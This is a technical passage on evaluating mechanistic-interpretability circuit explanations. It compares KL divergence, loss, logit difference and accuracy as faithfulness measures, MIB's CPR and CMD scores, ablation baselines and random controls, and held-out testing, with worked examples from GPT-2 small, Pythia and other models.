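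The two measures can also differ on which connections matter. In one experiment, McDougall and colleagues ablated L10H7's effect on later components but kept its direct effect on the logits. When they left the connection to L11H10 intact, the loss rose about half as much, but the KL divergence was nearly the same.

### Rare tokens and large effects

KL(clean ‖ ablated) gives little weight to tokens that have low probability under the clean model. Suppose an ablation raises a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 and shrinks all the others in proportion. The divergence is only 0.009 nats, but if that token comes next, the loss falls by 4.6 nats. The low weight is reasonable if the token does appear once in 10,000 times, but it is a flaw if the clean model's probabilities for such tokens are too low, or if the head's function includes adjusting them.

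Swapping the distributions would raise the divergence in this example to 0.036 nats but make lost predictions harder to detect. Suppose the clean model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the ablated model gives it almost none. The clean-first divergence grows without limit as the ablated probability approaches zero, whereas the reversed one never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The clean-first order is therefore better for testing whether an ablation has destroyed a prediction.

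Because of this sensitivity, a few positions can also dominate an average. Suppose removing a head causes a divergence of 1 nat at one position and 0.001 nats at each of 99 others. An explanation that is perfect at the first position and useless at the rest explains 91% of the effect, while one that is perfect at the other 99 and useless at the first explains only 9%.

### Three scores for copy suppression

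McDougall and colleagues' main score for CSPA, 76.9%, uses KL divergence. They also computed two versions from the loss. If $L$ is the normal loss on a completion, and $L_{\text{CSPA}}$ and $L_{\text{MA}}$ are the losses under CSPA and mean ablation, the two scores are

$$\text{net} = 1 - \frac{\overline{L_{\text{CSPA}} - L}}{\overline{L_{\text{MA}} - L}} \qquad\qquad \text{absolute} = 1 - \frac{\overline{|L_{\text{CSPA}} - L|}}{\overline{|L_{\text{MA}} - L|}}$$

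where the bars are averages over web text. The net score was 82% and the absolute score 45%.

Much of the difference between the two loss scores comes from cancellation. Suppose removing a head raises the loss by 0.5 on one completion and lowers it by 0.3 on another, while a preserving ablation changes the same losses by +0.2 and −0.2. The preserving ablation's net change is zero, so its net score is 100%. Its absolute changes add up to 0.4, compared with 0.8 for full removal, so its absolute score is 50%. Loss changes can often cancel this way for L10H7 because the head hurts the prediction on almost as many completions as it helps.

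KL divergence has no negative values to cancel, so the gap between 76.9% and 45% needs another explanation. It may arise because KL divergence gives little weight to unlikely tokens. CSPA keeps only the suppression of tokens that the model already considers likely, so it discards whatever L10H7 does to unlikely ones. That affects the loss when an unlikely token is correct, but it barely affects the KL divergence. Consistent with this, McDougall and colleagues found more completions with a KL divergence near zero and a sizeable change in loss than the reverse.

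"Copy Suppression: Comprehensively Understanding an Attention Head" attributes most of the low absolute score to the many completions where L10H7 is not very useful. CSPA's absolute score was 73.3% on the completions where the loss changed most, so it must have been much lower on the rest.

The scale of the measures probably matters too. KL divergence grows with the square of a small change, so a score of 76.9% corresponds to only about 52% on a scale proportional to the change, such as the absolute loss. This difference in scale would account for most of the gap between 76.9% and 45%.

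The 82% figure measures how much of L10H7's average benefit comes from copy suppression. The 76.9% figure overstates how closely copy suppression reproduces the head's effect on an ordinary completion, and 45% is probably a better guide to that.

### The model's predictions or the right answers

Loss compares the ablated model's predictions with the right answers, while KL divergence compares them with the intact model's predictions. Li and Janson argue for comparing with the intact model, which agrees with Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against judging faithfulness by human-supplied answers. Li and Janson imagine a model that computes a nearly optimal answer and then adds noise, which changes its predictions but not its average loss. An explanation that left out the noise would look complete when scored against the right answers, but comparing it with the model's own predictions would reveal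 the missing step.

Comparing the ablated model with the clean model also takes far less data than comparing it with ordinary text, because the clean model supplies a whole distribution for each context and text supplies only one next token. In the three-token example, a single observed token gives a change in loss of +0.34, −0.41 or −0.69. If the clean probabilities are correct, KL divergence gives the average change of 0.085 in one calculation, while estimating it from text with a standard error of 10% of its value would take about 2,100 observed tokens from the same context.

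The saving is valid for estimating the true loss only if the model's distribution is close to the real one, which Li and Janson concede may be a bad assumption. Larger models have a loss more than 1 nat below GPT-2's, so GPT-2's predictions must be more than 1 nat from the true distribution on average. Researchers could use a larger model's predictions in place of the true distribution, but those studying the most capable model would have no better model to use.

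Li and Janson's most important argument is that a circuit can beat the full model at producing right answers. A model may do worse on one task because of components that help it on other text. L10H7 is a likely example, since it helps on web text overall but works against the right name on IOI. A search for the circuit with the best IOI performance would remove this head, even though it affects the model's IOI predictions. No circuit can beat the full model at matching the full model's own output, so minimising KL divergence favours keeping such heads.

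In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Conmy and colleagues tested automatic circuit searches and found that a search can over-optimise a task-specific score. The resulting circuit performs the task more strongly than the original model does, so it doesn't describe that model accurately. For this reason, they prefer KL divergence to task-specific scores.

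### Why the gradient of KL is zero

KL divergence has a practical disadvantage when researchers want to test thousands of components. An exact test needs a separate run of the model for each one. Attribution patching avoids this by estimating every effect from a gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each activation. If $e$ is an activation on the clean prompt and $\tilde e$ its replacement, the estimated change in a score $L$ is

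$$\Delta L \approx (\tilde e - e)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial e}$$

This requires two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied the method to the connections between components in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. They point out that it cannot work with KL divergence. The divergence is zero when nothing has been ablated and can never be negative, so the unablated model is at a minimum, where every gradient is zero.

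The derivative makes this explicit. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ in the ablated model,

$$\frac{\partial D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}{\partial z_i} = q_i - p_i$$

Before any ablation, $q_i$ equals $p_i$, so the derivative is zero for every logit. An internal activation can affect the divergence only by changing the logits, so the gradient with respect to that activation is also zero. Attribution patching would therefore estimate that every component has no effect.

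Suppose the clean model gives two tokens equal probability and an ablation raises the logit of the first by 0.2. The divergence is 0.005 nats, but the gradient at the starting point is zero, so an estimate based on it is also zero. Halfway, where the logit has risen by 0.1, the gradient is 0.025, and multiplying it by the full change of 0.2 gives the correct 0.005.

Integrated gradients applies this idea at several points between the clean and replacement activations and averages the results. *SAGE* (2024), which proposes a framework for evaluating large sparse autoencoders, describes the method as a remedy for zero gradients. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes a version that uses KL divergence as the score. This lets researchers select a circuit with the same measure they will later use to judge it.

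Syed and colleagues instead switched to task-specific scores, such as the logit difference, whose gradients are not zero, but their estimates were still poor. On the Python documentation task, the estimates were about twice as large as the exact effects and explained only 27% of their variance. For the outliers the researchers examined, the score changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the initial slope overstated the total change.

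Yet on two of the three tasks, the method recovered circuits from earlier studies better than ACDC, which uses exact ablations. ACDC with KL divergence did best on the third. A rough estimate can be enough to separate important connections from unimportant ones, but not to predict how much an ablation would change the output.

Attention can also make a gradient misleadingly small, whichever faithfulness measure is used. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a head that divides its attention equally between two tokens with the same value vector. Lowering one token's attention score moves weight to the other and leaves the output unchanged. The gradient for each score is therefore zero, although lowering both scores would change the output. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) lists bias from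 such redistribution among the known failures of attribution patching and proposes a second-order correction.

### Logit difference, log-probability and accuracy

When a task has a known answer, researchers can use simpler measures. They respond very differently to the three-token example, where we now assume that the first token is correct and the second is its main competitor:

| Measure | Clean | Ablated |
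|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, first minus second | 1.25 | 0.51 |
| Log-probability of the first token | −0.36 | −0.69 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |

Accuracy doesn't change because the same token is still the most likely. An ablation can change accuracy only by moving the correct token into or out of first place.

Huang found both extremes of accuracy in GPT-2 small. The model got none of 200 simple additions right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. When continuing a repeated sequence of words, it was 99.5% accurate. A sufficiently damaging ablation would lower that figure, but a milder one might not. The average log-probability of the right word was −0.83, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.44. An ablation could reduce that to 0.3 without changing any answers, as long as the right word remained the most probable.

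Log-probability can still move in both cases, so Huang used it to select and test heads. (The arithmetic floor recurred in DistilGPT2, but that model's accuracy on the copying task was 90.0%, which leaves more room to observe damage.)

A measure such as log-probability can change even when a model already fails a task, but that change does not show that the model lost an ability. The average log-probability of the right sum was −7.44, or a probability of about 1 in 1,700, so the model could not do the addition in the first place. Halving that probability would still lower the log-probability by 0.69, the same amount as a fall from 0.8 to 0.4. *MIB* holds that a model should generally be able to perform a task before researchers look for the mechanism behind it, and its circuit comparison uses GPT-2 small only for IOI.

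The confidence interval is also misleading when the measured accuracy is zero. Huang's interval for arithmetic accuracy runs from 0.0% to 0.0% because it comes from resampling the same 200 wrong answers. A model with a true accuracy of 1.5% would have about a 5% chance of getting all 200 problems wrong.

Log-probability also has a ceiling. If an ablation cuts the right answer's lead over its only competitor from 10 logits to 5, the logit difference halves, but the log-probability falls by less than 0.01 and the KL divergence is about 0.006 nats. Whether this is a large effect depends on the question, since the ablated head supplied half of the model's preference for the right answer, but the model's predictions are almost the same without it.

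The logit difference suits studies of how components contribute to a particular choice, but two models can have the same logit difference and very different predictions. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend KL divergence when the full output matters. They think the measure matters most in exploratory work, where a poor one can point researchers to the wrong components. If a proposed circuit is right, all the measures should agree.

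### Faithfulness over many circuit sizes

A faithfulness score for a circuit also depends on how many connections the circuit includes. *MIB* therefore scores methods over a range of sizes. For a circuit $C$, it defines faithfulness as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with every component ablated. The measure $m$ is the logit difference between the right answer and the answer to the counterfactual prompt. A value of 1 means that the circuit and the full model have the same logit difference (the fully ablated model sets the zero point, a choice that also affects the score).

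Let $C_k$ be the circuit that a method finds when it may keep a proportion $k$ of the model's edges. *MIB* defines two scores, the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD):

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

CPR is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. It rewards methods that find components that help the model perform the task. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, and zero is best. It rewards circuits that reproduce the model's behavior, including its mistakes.

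The difference appears when a circuit outperforms the full model. Below, one made-up curve overshoots 1 and another stays there.

| Share of edges $k$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve that overshoots | 0 | 1 | 1.4 | 1 | 1.06 | 0.26 |
| Curve that stays at 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

To compute each area, multiply the width of every interval by the average height at its two ends. For the curve that overshoots,

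$$\text{CPR} = 0.2\times0.5 + 0.3\times1.2 + 0.5\times1.2 = 1.06$$

$$\text{CMD} = 0.2\times0.5 + 0.3\times0.2 + 0.5\times0.2 = 0.26$$

CPR gives the better score to the curve that overshoots 1, while CMD gives it to the curve that stays at 1. For a single set of circuits, CMD equals 1 − CPR plus twice the area by which the curve exceeds 1. That area is 0.16 here, so CMD is 1 − 1.06 + 0.32 = 0.26. If a curve never exceeds 1, CMD is just 1 − CPR, so the two scores contain the same information.

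*MIB* measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of edges to 100%, and uses the same averaging between them, so large circuits get most of the weight. The six sizes up to 5% of edges together determine only about 7% of the total, although people have the best chance of understanding those circuits. The full model alone contributes 0.25 to CPR, because its faithfulness is 1 by definition. Randomly chosen circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small have a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, the same scores a method would get if its circuits recovered nothing until they included the whole model.

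Reducing a curve to an area can even reverse a comparison. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, compared the IOI circuits of two further-trained versions of GPT-2 small, one of which had learned to withstand small hostile changes to its inputs. The ordinary version had the larger area under its curve, 0.87 compared with 0.60. It also reached 70% faithfulness with fewer edges, 512 compared with 1,000. But it needed 16,000 edges to reach 95%, while the robust version needed 2,000. Elimadi does not regard anything below 85% as a faithful circuit and bases the main conclusion on the higher thresholds. (The areas must give small circuits more weight than *MIB* does. A curve that reaches 95% with 2,000 of 32,491 edges and stays there would otherwise have an area close to 1.)

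### Negative components and CMD

On the benchmark's tasks, overshoot is often very large. Edin and colleagues report a CPR of 3.20 for IOI in Gemma-2-2B with a form of attribution patching that uses integrated gradients. *MIB* gives the same method a CMD of 0.04. These scores must come from different circuits, since a CPR of 3.20 implies a CMD of at least 2.20. For CPR, researchers keep the edges with the highest signed scores, which leaves out edges that work against the right answer, while for CMD they keep the edges with the largest absolute scores. A high CPR therefore shows that a method can identify helpful edges, but the circuits may behave very differently from the model.

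Edin and colleagues object that CMD penalises methods for correctly detecting negative components. Suppose three edges each add 2 to the logit difference and a fourth subtracts 3, so the full model scores 3. A method that measures all four effects correctly adds the negative edge first, while one that wrongly estimates that edge's effect as zero adds it last.

| Edges kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | CMD |
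|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ with correct scores | 0 | −1 | −0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 1.13 |
| $f$ with the negative edge missed | 0 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2 | 1 | 0.54 |

The method with the correct scores has a CMD about twice as bad. The objection is sound, but the example also shows why *MIB* argues for a penalty for leaving out negative edges, because without the fourth edge the circuit's logit difference is twice the model's. The problem comes from adding edges in order of absolute size without considering how their effects combine.

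*MIB* also includes Li and Janson's uniform gradient sampling, which avoids this ordering during its search. It learns which edges to keep by training masks to preserve the model's behaviour. For IOI in GPT-2 small, it has a CPR of 0.97 and a CMD of 0.03, so its circuits barely overshoot. A circuit that imitates the model should have a CPR near 1, although ranking by CPR puts this method far below Edin and colleagues' own, which scores 2.24.

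## Baselines for a faithfulness score

A remaining divergence of 0.02 nats could come from a good explanation of an important head or a useless explanation of a minor one. Researchers therefore convert the divergence to a percentage on a scale where the intact model is 100%, since its divergence from itself is zero, and a fully ablated model is 0%.

### The zero point

The intact model is the same in every test, but the fully ablated model depends on the ablation method. Suppose a preserving ablation leaves a divergence of 0.02 nats. If removing the whole head causes a divergence of 0.10, the effect explained is 1 − 0.02/0.10, or 80%. If removing it causes a divergence of only 0.033, the effect explained is about 39%.

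A difference of this size is realistic. For the median component in Li and Janson's IOI tests, ablating with the optimal constant did about a third as much damage as ablating with the mean. They attribute the excess damage to spoofing, so an explanation scored against mean ablation gets some credit for avoiding damage that the mean caused. The optimal constant gives the smallest denominator of any total ablation, and therefore the lowest score for a given remaining divergence.

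The numerator can change too, because a preserving ablation also has to replace the parts it removes with something. CSPA, for instance, uses a mean for the source tokens it filters out. If a better constant reduced the remaining divergence from 0.02 to 0.01, the score against 0.033 would rise from 39% to 70%. Converting a published percentage to a different replacement value requires running both ablations again.

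The change in the numerator can be dramatic. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe CircuitKIT, a software library for finding and testing circuits. Its faithfulness score is

$$F = \frac{s_C - s_0}{s_1 - s_0}$$

where $s_C$ is the circuit's result on the task, and $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the full model's results on the clean and corrupted prompts. Neither reference point involves an ablation, so the replacement value affects only the numerator. Seth and colleagues tested a circuit for refusing harmful requests in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. It scored 0.85 when everything outside it took activations from harmless requests, and −2.61 when they set everything outside it to zero. In the second test, the circuit leaned further towards complying with harmful requests than the full model does with harmless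 ones.

The two ablations in a score must also act on the same paths. McDougall and colleagues mean-ablate only L10H7's direct effect because that is all CSPA changes. If they had also ablated the head's indirect effects, the denominator would have included damage that CSPA cannot cause, and an explanation that preserved none of the direct effect could have scored above zero.

### Small denominators

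Most heads in GPT-2 small have far less effect than the 0.10 nats in the example. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, ablated every head in five of the model's layers, one at a time, and measured the KL divergence:

| Layer | Median head | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0014 | 0.0021 |
| 3 | 0.0008 | 0.0011 |
| 6 | 0.0012 | 0.0015 |
| 9 | 0.0019 | 0.0025 |
| 11 | 0.0017 | 0.0050 |

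The maxima are uncertain because a figure caption in the same paper gives about 0.4 nats for a head in layer 9, 160 times the largest value listed for that layer. But a single outlier would barely change the medians.

If the divergence in the denominator is 0.001 nats, a remaining divergence of 0.0002 nats gives a score of 80%. If that remaining divergence were underestimated by 0.0005 nats, the true score would be only 30%. With a denominator of 0.10 nats, the same error would change the score by half a percentage point. Minor heads have small denominators, so their scores are hard to interpret unless researchers also report both divergences in nats.

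CircuitKIT marks the score as invalid instead of reporting a number if the full model's results on the clean and corrupted prompts are almost equal or in the wrong order.

### The same ablation on other heads

An explanation can also score well because the test is lenient. Researchers can check for this by applying the same preserving ablation to components the explanation does not describe. If the explanation is specific to one head, the other components should score much lower.

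McDougall and colleagues ran CSPA on all 36 heads in the last three layers of GPT-2 small. Earlier heads mostly have small direct effects, so their scores would have had small denominators. L10H7 scored highest, but CSPA also recovered more than 50% of the KL divergence for many other heads.

KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the error, so a score of 50% still leaves typical errors about 71% as large as those from removing the head.

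Some of the other heads may also deserve a high score, since L11H10 performs copy suppression too. Name Mover Heads copy the token they attend to, so that token is likely to be among the strongest predictions, and the QK step would keep it. McDougall and colleagues also ran a version that keeps positive projections, which should suit copying heads better. But the QK step removes little from almost any head that acts on plausible next words, since it keeps those words' full result vectors and the head's own attention weights.

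The 76.9% is still a valid measure of fit. It compares two divergences for L10H7, and neither changes because another head also does well. What it can't show is how much of the fit depends on the details of copy suppression. Suppose a typical late head scored 50% for reasons unrelated to the explanation. L10H7 would then have covered 54% of the distance from that background to a perfect score:

$$\frac{76.9 - 50}{100 - 50} \approx 0.54$$

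The 50% is illustrative. The correction would be too harsh if the other heads scored well because they actually copy or suppress predicted tokens.

The evidence from the weights is more specific to L10H7. In McDougall and colleagues' test of the QK weights, the matching key nearly always ranked first for L10H7. When they repeated the test on the Name Mover Heads, the best median rank for the matching key in any version was 561. They also ran the test on every head in GPT-2 Medium. Two heads stood out, and both were among the three that most opposed the right answer on IOI. These comparisons are therefore stronger evidence than the 76.9% that L10H7 specialises in copy suppression.

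### What each baseline rules out

Other baselines keep the ablation the same but apply it to different components or directions. Each tests a particular rival explanation for the result:

| Baseline | Rival explanation |
|---|---|
| The same number of random heads | Removing any few heads would do as much damage |
| Random heads from the same layers | Any heads in those layers would do |
| A random circuit of the same size | Any part of the model that large would do |
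| The components with the largest weights | Large weights matter whatever the task |
| A random projection of the same rank | Any few directions would do |

(The wrong-category programs in Hayes and colleagues' experiment tested another rival, that any attention pattern would do.)

Matching by layer is important because some layers are more fragile than others. In Huang's copying experiment, random heads from the selected heads' layers did more damage than random heads from the whole model, though far less than the selected heads. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* gives a clear example of a successful comparison within one layer. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), researchers zeroed heads in the first layer of a transformer and measured both its accuracy on a test task and its ordinary language-modelling loss:

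| Heads zeroed | Task accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 1.706 |
| The four selected heads | 15.1% | 1.823 |
| Four other heads | 84.7% | 1.802 |
| A random set | 83.1% | 1.754 |
| All 16 heads | 12.9% | 3.963 |

Zeroing the four other heads raised the loss by 0.096, nearly as much as the 0.117 from zeroing the selected heads, but accuracy on the task did not fall. General damage to the model therefore can't explain why accuracy collapsed when the selected heads were zeroed. The comparison has only two control sets, but the difference in accuracy is so large that more control sets would be unlikely to eliminate it.

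Sometimes a control fails or doesn't exist. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) mean-ablated groups of heads involved in induction. In GPT-Neo-125M, ablating random heads from the same layers destroyed 97.1% of the behaviour, and ablating random heads matched only by number destroyed 63.5%. The paper therefore treats that model as a caveat, not as evidence.

In Pythia-2.8B, the group contained 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, including more than half of the heads in 17 layers. Those layers had too few other heads for a separate control, so the layer-matched set had to share 222 heads with the group. Ablating the group destroyed 97.1% of the behaviour, and ablating the layer-matched set destroyed 90.5%. Ablating 443 heads from outside the group destroyed only 2.9%. This rules out the number of heads as the cause, but the effect could still come from the layers they are in.

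Researchers can match control heads on more than their layer. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) ablated eight sets of 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes images and text. It compared each set with 20 random sets from the same layers and 20 more that also matched how strongly the heads attended to images. Seven sets did more damage than any of their 40 controls. The eighth did more damage than every attention-matched control but not every control matched only by layer, so matching an extra property does not always make a baseline harder to beat.

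The number of random controls limits how strong the evidence from a comparison can be. With 20 controls, a selected set no different from a random one would still beat them all 4.8% of the time (1 in 21). With 250 controls, this falls to 0.4%.

### Random circuits

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used the search algorithm ACDC to find 75 circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of words. For each circuit, they drew 100 random sets with the same number of edges, and every circuit outperformed all 100 of its random sets.

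This shows that not just any set of edges of that size would work, but the random sets were at a severe disadvantage because their edges did not have to connect. Induction needs a chain of at least three edges, from the input through a previous-token head and an induction head to the output. The Pythia-1.4B circuits kept about 2.8% of all edges, so a random set of that size has about a 1 in 46,000 chance ($0.028^3$) of including any particular chain of three. In Pythia-70M, where the circuits kept about 31%, the chance is 3%.

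A baseline that every circuit beats can't be used to rank the methods that produced the circuits. The average overlap between the 75 circuits ranged from about 0.37 to 0.79, depending on the model, but all of them got the same perfect result. Makou and colleagues compared ACDC with attribution patching using integrated gradients, at matched circuit sizes. In models larger than 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits recovered 79% to 99% of the model's accuracy, while those from attribution patching recovered 2% to 15%. If the random sets had an accuracy near zero, both methods could beat them every time.

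The margin over a baseline would be more informative than a count of wins, but a weak baseline can still mislead. Makou and colleagues found separate circuits for words of different frequencies, and some edges appeared in only one frequency group's circuits. Adding these edges to the core that all groups shared raised accuracy on that group's words by 0.12 to 0.76 on average, depending on the model. The same number of random edges contributed only 1% to 3%.

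By that comparison, the edges look specialised for words of a certain frequency. But they improved accuracy on the other groups' words 81% to 97% as much. A circuit found under a different condition was a much better baseline here than a random one, because it tested whether the edges simply help with copying in general.

How hard the random baseline is to beat also depends on how researchers run the circuit. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing connections if the circuit includes at least one of them. For Makou and colleagues' circuits, this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected edges. It would also help random circuits. A component halfway through Pythia-1.4B has about 200 outgoing edges, so a random 2.8% of the model's edges would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time. The test would then keep all 200, and the random circuit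 would contain most of the model.

### Baseline scores in CircuitKIT

CircuitKIT includes comparisons with random circuits and with the components that have the largest weights, both matched to the circuit's size. It reports an improvement ratio for each baseline $b$ and, for the random circuits, the number of standard deviations by which the real one exceeds their mean:

$$I_b = \frac{s_C}{s_b} \qquad\qquad z = \frac{s_C - \bar s}{\sigma}$$

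Here $s_b$ is the baseline's result, and $\bar s$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over the random circuits.

Seth and colleagues tested circuits for two tasks, IOI and greater-than, in six models with 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters. All twelve circuits beat the random baseline. Five scored 1.2 to 7.2 times as high as the random circuits. For the other seven, the random circuits scored zero or less, so CircuitKIT displayed a flag instead of a ratio.

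These circuits were much larger than Makou and colleagues', keeping about 70% of the model's heads and MLPs. A random selection of the same size contains, on average, 70% of the circuit, so it is a far stronger baseline than a random selection matched to a smaller circuit.

A test of sufficiency can be almost useless when the sets of heads it compares overlap this much. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) ranked the heads of three vision-language models by importance and kept more and more of them until the behaviour returned. Random rankings gave similar curves, because the sets large enough to restore the behaviour mostly contained the same heads. Removing heads separated the rankings clearly. Ablating the top 12 did drastic damage, while reducing faithfulness to 0.1 with randomly chosen heads took a median of 91 heads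 in Gemma, 208 in Ministral and 576 in InternVL.

CircuitKIT's ratios are difficult to compare across models. On IOI, the circuits in Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B both had perfect faithfulness scores with counterfactual activations, but their ratios were 7.2 and 1.2 because the random circuits reached 14% of the real circuit's score in Llama and 83% in Gemma. The difference may depend more on how well each model tolerates random deletions than on how good its circuit is.

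The ratio is also unstable when the random average is close to zero. If a circuit scores 2, a random average of 0.01 gives a ratio of 200, and a random average of −0.01 gives −200, which has no meaningful interpretation. The $z$ score avoids this problem, but it can become very large when the random circuits all fail in the same way and their scores barely vary.

Selecting components by weight can be a harder baseline than selecting them at random. The refusal circuit scored 1.71 times as high as the random circuits and 1.44 times as high as the circuit with the largest weights. Beating the largest-weight circuit is evidence that the search found something about refusal, and not only components that are large for any task.

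A random baseline can also show that a circuit adds nothing. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned models by updating only the 30% of parameters that a circuit ranked as most important. This did much less harm to general language modelling than updating all the parameters, but updating a random 30% did about as little harm. Across 16 combinations of selection method and model, the average difference in task accuracy between circuit-based and random selection was −0.1 percentage points.

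### Random directions

The corresponding baseline for a projection ablation is a random projection of the same rank. No published study appears to have tested this baseline on a single attention head's output. Ahmad and colleagues compared their learned masks with random ones, but those masks selected from the singular directions of the whole model. The closest direct tests involve subspaces of a whole layer's representation.

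*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) reports a projection experiment on two-dimensional subspaces learned for several categories, and repeats it with 15 random subspaces per layer. The learned subspaces had effects 24 to 319 times as large as those of the random subspaces, depending on the model.

Part of this advantage is built into the comparison. As Bell shows, a projection onto $k$ of $d$ dimensions captures on average $k/d$ of a randomly oriented vector's squared length. With 4,096 dimensions, two random directions capture only about 0.05% of it, so removing them changes almost nothing. The comparison rules out that any two directions would have the same effect, but any two that the model uses heavily still might.

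*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) acknowledges the same weakness in its own control. The random subspace had the same rank and was in the same three layers as the subspace under study, but held a much smaller share of the residual stream. The experiment also used only one random subspace, so it doesn't show how much the result would vary between draws.

The problem would be just as serious for a preserving ablation of an attention head. In GPT-2 small, a head's output lies in a 64-dimensional subspace, so keeping only its component along a random direction in that subspace would preserve about 1.6% of the output's squared length. That is close to deleting the head, so almost any sensible explanation would do better.

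A control that holds as much of the output as the explained direction cannot also match its rank. Suppose the explained direction holds 40% of the output's squared length and the other 63 directions share the remaining 60% equally. A control would need about 42 of those directions to hold as much. Researchers could run one control matched for rank and another matched for squared length.

Researchers could also compare changes of equal size. Bell added noise of equal length to two sets of directions in layer 6 of GPT-2 small, so the size of the noise can't explain a difference in effect. Noise in the 128 directions to which the model's loss was most sensitive caused a KL divergence of 1.08 nats, compared with 0.47 nats for noise in the remaining directions.

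For CSPA, a more informative control would project each result vector onto the unembedding vector of a different token from the same context. This would preserve the rank and type of direction but break the link between the token the head attends to and the token it suppresses. If L10H7 still scored well, the likely reason would be that the test is lenient. Running the same control on the other late heads would help explain why so many of them score above 50%.

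## Testing on held-out data

Comparing the selected heads with random heads is fair only if the test prompts weren't used to select them. Researchers who pick heads for their effect on some prompts and then score them on the same prompts will overestimate the effect. They usually avoid this by holding back some data that they don't use to select, fit or tune the explanation.

### How selection inflates a score

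Suppose none of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small affects a certain task, but each measured effect has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats. The five highest measurements will average about 0.108 nats, or 2.16 standard deviations, by luck alone. On new prompts, the same five heads will average zero.

Random controls don't expose the problem if they use the same prompts. The average effect of five random heads would vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.022 nats, so the average for the selected five would be almost five standard deviations above zero.

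In practice some heads do have an effect, and luck accounts for only part of the measured difference. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance of the true effects across heads and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the errors. If both follow normal distributions, the share of a selected head's advantage over the average head that remains on new prompts is, on average,

$$r = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

The share of an apparent advantage that remains on held-out data equals the correlation between the effects measured on two separate sets of prompts, so researchers can estimate it by splitting their data. If the correlation is 0.5, half of the apparent advantage will disappear.

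Fitting a replacement constant biases the result the other way and makes a head look less important than it is. Let $\hat a$ be the constant that does the least damage on the fitting prompts, and $\hat\Delta$ the average damage on those prompts. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\hat\Delta(\hat a) \;\le\; \Delta(a^*) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,\Delta(\hat a)$$

On average, the score on the fitting prompts is too low and the score on new prompts is too high, so reporting both gives a rough range for the true optimal gap. Learned scales and masks are more likely to overfit because they have more fitted parameters. McDougall and colleagues' improved query projection, for example, has roughly 100,000.

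Hayes and colleagues pick the best of many programs for each head by its attention overlap, then grade the program by that same overlap. This selection also biases the scores, though probably only slightly if each score averages over many tokens.

Testing on new prompts can't correct for a favourable choice of ablation settings. Miller and colleagues showed that these settings shift the IOI circuit's score systematically, so a setting that inflates a circuit's score on one set of prompts will probably inflate it on another. Researchers have to choose the settings in advance or report results for all of them.

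### A split of 100 and 100 prompts

Huang followed this logic in the copying experiment on GPT-2 small, using the corrected hook. Before measuring any head, Huang divided the 200 prompts into 100 discovery prompts and 100 held-out prompts. The procedure was then as follows:

1. Zero each of the 144 heads in turn and record the average fall in the log-probability of the right word on the discovery prompts.
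2. Select the five heads with the largest falls.
3. Measure the same heads on the held-out prompts.
4. Compare their average with 1,000 random sets of five heads, and with 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers that exclude the selected heads.

The effects on the two halves had a rank correlation of 0.974. By the formula above, selection should have inflated the selected heads' advantage by only about 3%. This estimate is rough because the formula requires an ordinary correlation and normal distributions.

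On the held-out prompts, removing one of the selected heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 nats on average, which multiplies the right word's probability by about 0.66. None of the 2,000 control sets matched this. Huang repeated the procedure on DistilGPT2:

| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between halves | 0.974 | 0.957 |
| Held-out effect, selected heads | 0.412 | 0.586 |
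| Held-out effect, random heads | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Held-out effect, heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Effect on copying minus effect on arithmetic, selected heads | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| The same difference, random heads | 0.011 | 0.023 |

These figures are averages of single-head effects. Huang built the control sets from the 144 effects already measured and never removed five heads together, so the results don't show what a joint ablation would do.

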